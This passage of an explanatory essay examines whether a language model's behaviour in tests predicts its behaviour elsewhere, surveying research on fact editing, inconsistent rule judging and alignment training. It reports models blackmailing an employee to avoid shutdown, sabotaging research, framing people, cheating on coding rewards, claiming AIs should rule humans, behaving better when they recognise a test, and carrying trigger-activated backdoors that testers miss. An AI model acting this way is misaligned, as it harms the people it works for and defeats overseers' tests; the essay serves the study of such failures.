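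Replacing a fact doesn't necessarily remove it either. After the edits in Shi's experiments, models named the new country at least 97 per cent of the time when asked directly. But in a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the pattern for "her country" in a two-hop question was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent before the edit. The old fact was still influencing the next step of the computation.

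Synthetic documents can also leave traces of the old fact. While reasoning about cakes, a Qwen model trained on the false temperature wrote that 350°F was the common advice, then chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues mention that other researchers have explored using such documents to corrupt a model's knowledge of subjects with dangerous uses. The cases of gravity and cakes suggest that the original information could survive that treatment. But both involve very common facts, which appear in many forms in the training text. A fact that appeared there only a few times may have fewer entries and be easier to remove completely.

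## What the evidence implies for predicting behaviour

Developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet in use, so they have to predict its behaviour in the rest. In *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven uses the banana experiment to question such predictions. The argument goes roughly like this:

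1. A model uses different mechanisms for closely related claims, such as stating that bananas are yellow and confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.
2. When a model contradicts itself, its two answers may therefore come from different parts of it. There need not be one belief that the model holds inconsistently.
3. To predict behaviour in one situation from behaviour in a similar one, developers have to assume that the model is coherent. If it isn't, good behaviour in the first situation may not predict good behaviour in the second.

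In an interview with Heaven, Josh Batson compares a model to a book that says on page five that pizza is the best food and on page 17 that pasta is. He says that someone who asks what the book really thinks has misunderstood what a book is. The Decoder also quotes this comparison. Batson adds that a user might be talking to Claude until it "wanders off", and then be talking to something else.

### Whether the conclusion follows

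Models sometimes use different mechanisms for related claims. Wang and colleagues' small transformers stored many facts twice, and the model trained on a false law of gravity used that law in calculations but rejected it when asked to criticise it. But a single swap of France for China changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. How much related claims share a mechanism depends on the fact and on the training, so Heaven's first step holds only in some cases.

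There is good evidence that a model can contradict itself because it stores related facts in separate parts. But a contradiction doesn't show that the facts are stored separately, because sampling from a single uncertain record also produces contradictions.

Batson's comparison to a book fits a model's computation less well than it fits the training text, which comes from many writers who disagree. Nothing on page 17 of a printed book depends on page 5, but a model computes both answers with the same weights and often with the same patterns for the entities involved.

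The third step is the weakest, because a prediction can succeed without a shared mechanism. Suppose a model has to follow 100 rules, and that it has entirely separate mechanisms for following them in conversation and in work as an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task). The developer trained it well on 80 of the rules, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of following each of them in either setting. Training on the other 20 was poor, and the chance is 30 per cent. The chance that it follows a rule as an agent is then

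after following it in conversation: 0.74 / 0.82 = 90 per cent

after breaking it in conversation: 0.08 / 0.18 = 44 per cent

The conversation test is quite informative about how the model will behave in agent work, although the two settings share only the care that went into training. The test would not be informative if the developer had trained the model well for conversation but neglected agent work.

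A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in two situations, because it may respond to whether a situation looks like a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in certain tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When the researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. A model with perfectly unified values could therefore still be hard to predict.

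### From facts to values

Heaven also reasons from how a model handles a fact, the colour of a banana, to how it behaves. A fact about Quellia might appear in a few documents, always in the same order. A disposition such as honesty bears on a very wide range of texts and tasks. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, varied training text let models use a fact outside the passage where they had learned it. Honesty also has no obvious reverse, unlike a fact about a capital. A failure to reverse facts is therefore poor evidence about whether honesty will carry over from one task to another.

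The judging claim has a closer counterpart in behaviour. Saying that blackmail is wrong and refraining from blackmail are different tasks, and a model could learn them separately. The joining claim may have a counterpart too. To apply a rule, a model has to identify the rule that covers the situation and then work out what it requires, which resembles the two steps of a two-hop question. The two-hop experiments tested only facts, so this is only a possibility.

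Models can also apply rules inconsistently when the rules are in the prompt and don't have to be retrieved from their weights. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave models rules in the prompt and asked whether replies to users broke them. One reply told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without advising the parent to ask a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when given the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

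In almost all the inconsistencies, models were more lenient about a rule when it was part of a longer list, and the inconsistencies became more common as the list grew. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training the judge further and making the rules clearer did. The rule was in the prompt both times, and the surrounding text caused the contradictory verdicts, though a developer who saw only the verdicts might suspect that the model stored two separate records of the rule.

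### Training that mainly improves the test

Language models may behave unpredictably even if separate mechanisms don't imply that they will. The most direct evidence comes from attempts to train models to behave well.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. When the models worked as agents in fictional scenarios, they sometimes did something seriously wrong to achieve their goal. In one scenario, the model learned that an employee was about to have it shut down and was also having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. The other two involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over the three scenarios.

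The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on replies in which it resisted the temptation. They also tried a quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
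| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, so a developer who measured only these scenarios would have no reason to prefer either. The difference appeared in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained to give advice did best in the audit, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this narrow training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

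Something similar happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic scenarios, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had used the broader methods.

The researchers trace the original failure to a gap in the training data. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tools. In unfamiliar agent tasks, they think, the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one experiment that supports this, the model misbehaved considerably more often in the sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct may have been tied to the name.

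This resembles how Allen-Zhu and Li's models tied a person's employer to the preceding sentence instead of to the person. The remedies are also similar. Kutasov and colleagues added varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to existing conversations about harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. Training on these versions improved conduct in the agent scenarios faster than training on the originals. The parallel is only suggestive, because nobody has traced the circuits involved.

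Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same division in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model they trained on coding tasks learned to cheat, then misbehaved in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks.

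Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Although this is a general judgement and not a measurement, Lindsey is a researcher at the company that trains Claude and has access to many results that outsiders don't see. This judgement supports Heaven's conclusion more directly than the banana experiment does.

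### Narrow training with wide effects

Training a language model to do one bad thing can change its behaviour in unrelated situations, which we would not expect if a separate mechanism produced its behaviour in each one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AIs should rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

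A control experiment helps explain what the model had learned. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version didn't become misaligned. The code was equally flawed in both versions, but writing it amounted to deceiving the user only in the original. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive users this way, and applied it to unrelated conversations.

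In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o and found a feature associated with villainous or toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved that model's behaviour. This is good evidence for a shared representation of character that influences many tasks.

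The misbehaviour spread unevenly, though. Even on the selected questions, the model trained on insecure code usually gave acceptable answers, and it misbehaved more often when it had to answer in a format that looked like code. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase, its answers to other questions were almost always fine, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have concluded that the model was safe.

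Good conduct can also spread from one situation to another, as the model that gave advice about dilemmas shows. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material was aimed at the blackmail scenario, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

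Models that could answer more factual questions about the constitution also tended to blackmail less often. We would have little reason to expect this correlation if their answers and their behaviour drew on unrelated records. But the correlation doesn't prove that the two share a record, because training on more documents could have improved each separately.

Misbehaviour in the agent scenarios depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning in the examples. It was about 1 per cent when Claude had rewritten each reply in the advice about dilemmas to fit the constitution better, and 19 per cent without that step. The researchers conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action alone. In a related result that Anthropic lists as *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), teaching a model its specification improved how well later alignment training generalised.

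Even training aimed at a particular measurement can have broader effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents worked to raise a model's scores on public benchmarks, but the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits made up of long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods were the most successful of many attempts, so broad improvement is achievable but may not be typical.

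### Training what a model would say if interrupted

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an experiment relevant to the judging claim as it applies to values. The work on the J-space suggests that the patterns a model uses to put a thought into words also guide its silent reasoning. If so, changing what a model would say about a situation should change what it does in that situation.

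In counterfactual reflection training, researchers interrupted a model in situations with an ethical side and trained it to state the relevant ethical principles when asked to reflect. They did not train it to act differently, but its behaviour improved when they later let it proceed in such situations without interruption.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the improvement. During the uninterrupted runs, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space, although the model had no reason to write them. When the researchers removed these patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. This would be surprising if the model used one record to state its principles and another, unconnected one to act on them.

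This is the clearest case in which what a model states and what it does depend on the same internal patterns, and it counts against a strong reading of Heaven's first step. It shows that a particular kind of training can produce this connection, but a developer can't assume that the connection exists for values the model learned in some other way.

### What a model can report about itself

An easier way to predict a model's behaviour would be to ask the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe behaviour they learned only from examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on economic choices in which the assistant always took the riskier option. The examples never described this as a preference for risk, but the model later described itself as bold and willing to take risks when asked about itself. Another model,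 trained to write insecure code, reported that its code was insecure.

Like the model that identified "City 50337", these models combined many separate examples into a general statement. The statement described their own behaviour, and they had not been trained to make it, so a model's learned behaviour and its descriptions of itself can't be completely separate.

The reports failed for behaviour that depended on a trigger, such as a phrase that switched the model from cautious to risky choices. The models could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on something unusual in the prompt, even when the trigger was absent. But they couldn't name the trigger. Betley and colleagues explain this as a case of the reversal curse, because the two orders are

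training: trigger → behaviour

question: behaviour → trigger

A test supported the explanation. When the researchers added training examples with the order reversed, much as Golovneva and colleagues did, the models could produce the trigger in some cases.

Asking a model to disclose its own faults may therefore produce misleading answers. The question "In what circumstances would you deceive a user?" names the behaviour and asks for the condition, which reverses the order of training. A model might deny, without intending to hide anything, that such circumstances exist, and still deceive users whenever those circumstances arise. "What would you do if a user wrote this?" follows the order of training and is more likely to get an accurate answer, but the tester has to think of the right circumstance first.

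Asking a model to predict its own behaviour can work quite well. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had been trained on records of that behaviour. The first model apparently had some access to its own tendencies beyond what the records showed. The method worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

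Other comparisons are less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, Ruoxi Xu and colleagues (2025) paired questions asking for an opinion or value with questions asking the model to choose an action in a situation where it applied. Across models and subjects, the paired answers often did not match. Training models on only one kind of question changed answers to the other kind little or unpredictably. Xu and colleagues suggest that the knowledge behind words and deeds is not in one unified space, which is close to the judging claim. But the "deeds" they tested are also answers to questions, so a model that chooses the honest option in these tests could still act differently when given real tools and a long task.

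The wording of a question about values can affect a model's answer. The models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on the constitution gave answers that matched it less consistently when asked what they themselves thought than when asked what Claude thinks. The gap was also present in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. So a model can describe its intended character accurately without fully identifying with it, and a tester who asks only about "Claude" would overestimate how well the training had worked.

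Testers rely heavily on another kind of self-report, a model's written reasoning. Lindsey warns that it is becoming less informative as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Checking self-reports against internal patterns, such as those in the J-space, may therefore become more important.

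### What to vary in a test

A developer can apply these results by changing one feature of the test at a time to see whether a model will follow a rule. The table uses a rule like the one in the melatonin case, that the model should refer users to a doctor when they ask for medical advice.

| Feature | One version of the test | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Ask what the model would do if a user claimed to be a nurse | Ask which claims by a user would lead it to drop the rule |
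| Language | Ask about melatonin in English | Ask the same question in Persian |
| Format | Have the model judge a reply against this rule alone | Have it judge the reply against the full list of rules |
| Setting | Put the question in an ordinary conversation | Have the model order medicines with software tools |
| Knowledge or conduct | Ask what the rule requires | Make a request that tempts the model to break it, without mentioning the rule |

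Direction matters most for facts and triggers. A chatbot that answers questions about a company's products may correctly state which ingredient a product contains but fail to list the products that contain that ingredient, so a test that follows the order of information on the company's product pages will overstate the chatbot's reliability. Most of the evidence on languages also concerns facts. It gives developers a reason to check rules in each language they support, but they can't use it to estimate how often the rules will fail to carry over.

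The last row deserves the most effort. A perfect score on questions about a rule shows that the model can state the rule, and the results on blackmail show that two models that score equally well on one set of temptations can score differently on others. Developers should keep some tests of conduct out of training, and these tests should differ from the training examples in more than wording.

Random variation can look like inconsistency, so each version needs several runs. If a model follows the rule in 80 per cent of runs in one format, two runs in that format will disagree 32 per cent of the time. Disagreement between formats is informative only if it occurs more often than that. Averages can also hide inconsistency. A model that passes 90 per cent of tests might fail a tenth of the time in every language, or it might fail every time in Persian, and the second failure is much easier to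 predict and repair.

Tests still have to resemble real use, and models are getting better at detecting when they don't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each would misbehave. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with observations from real use and AI agents that search for situations where a model misbehaves.
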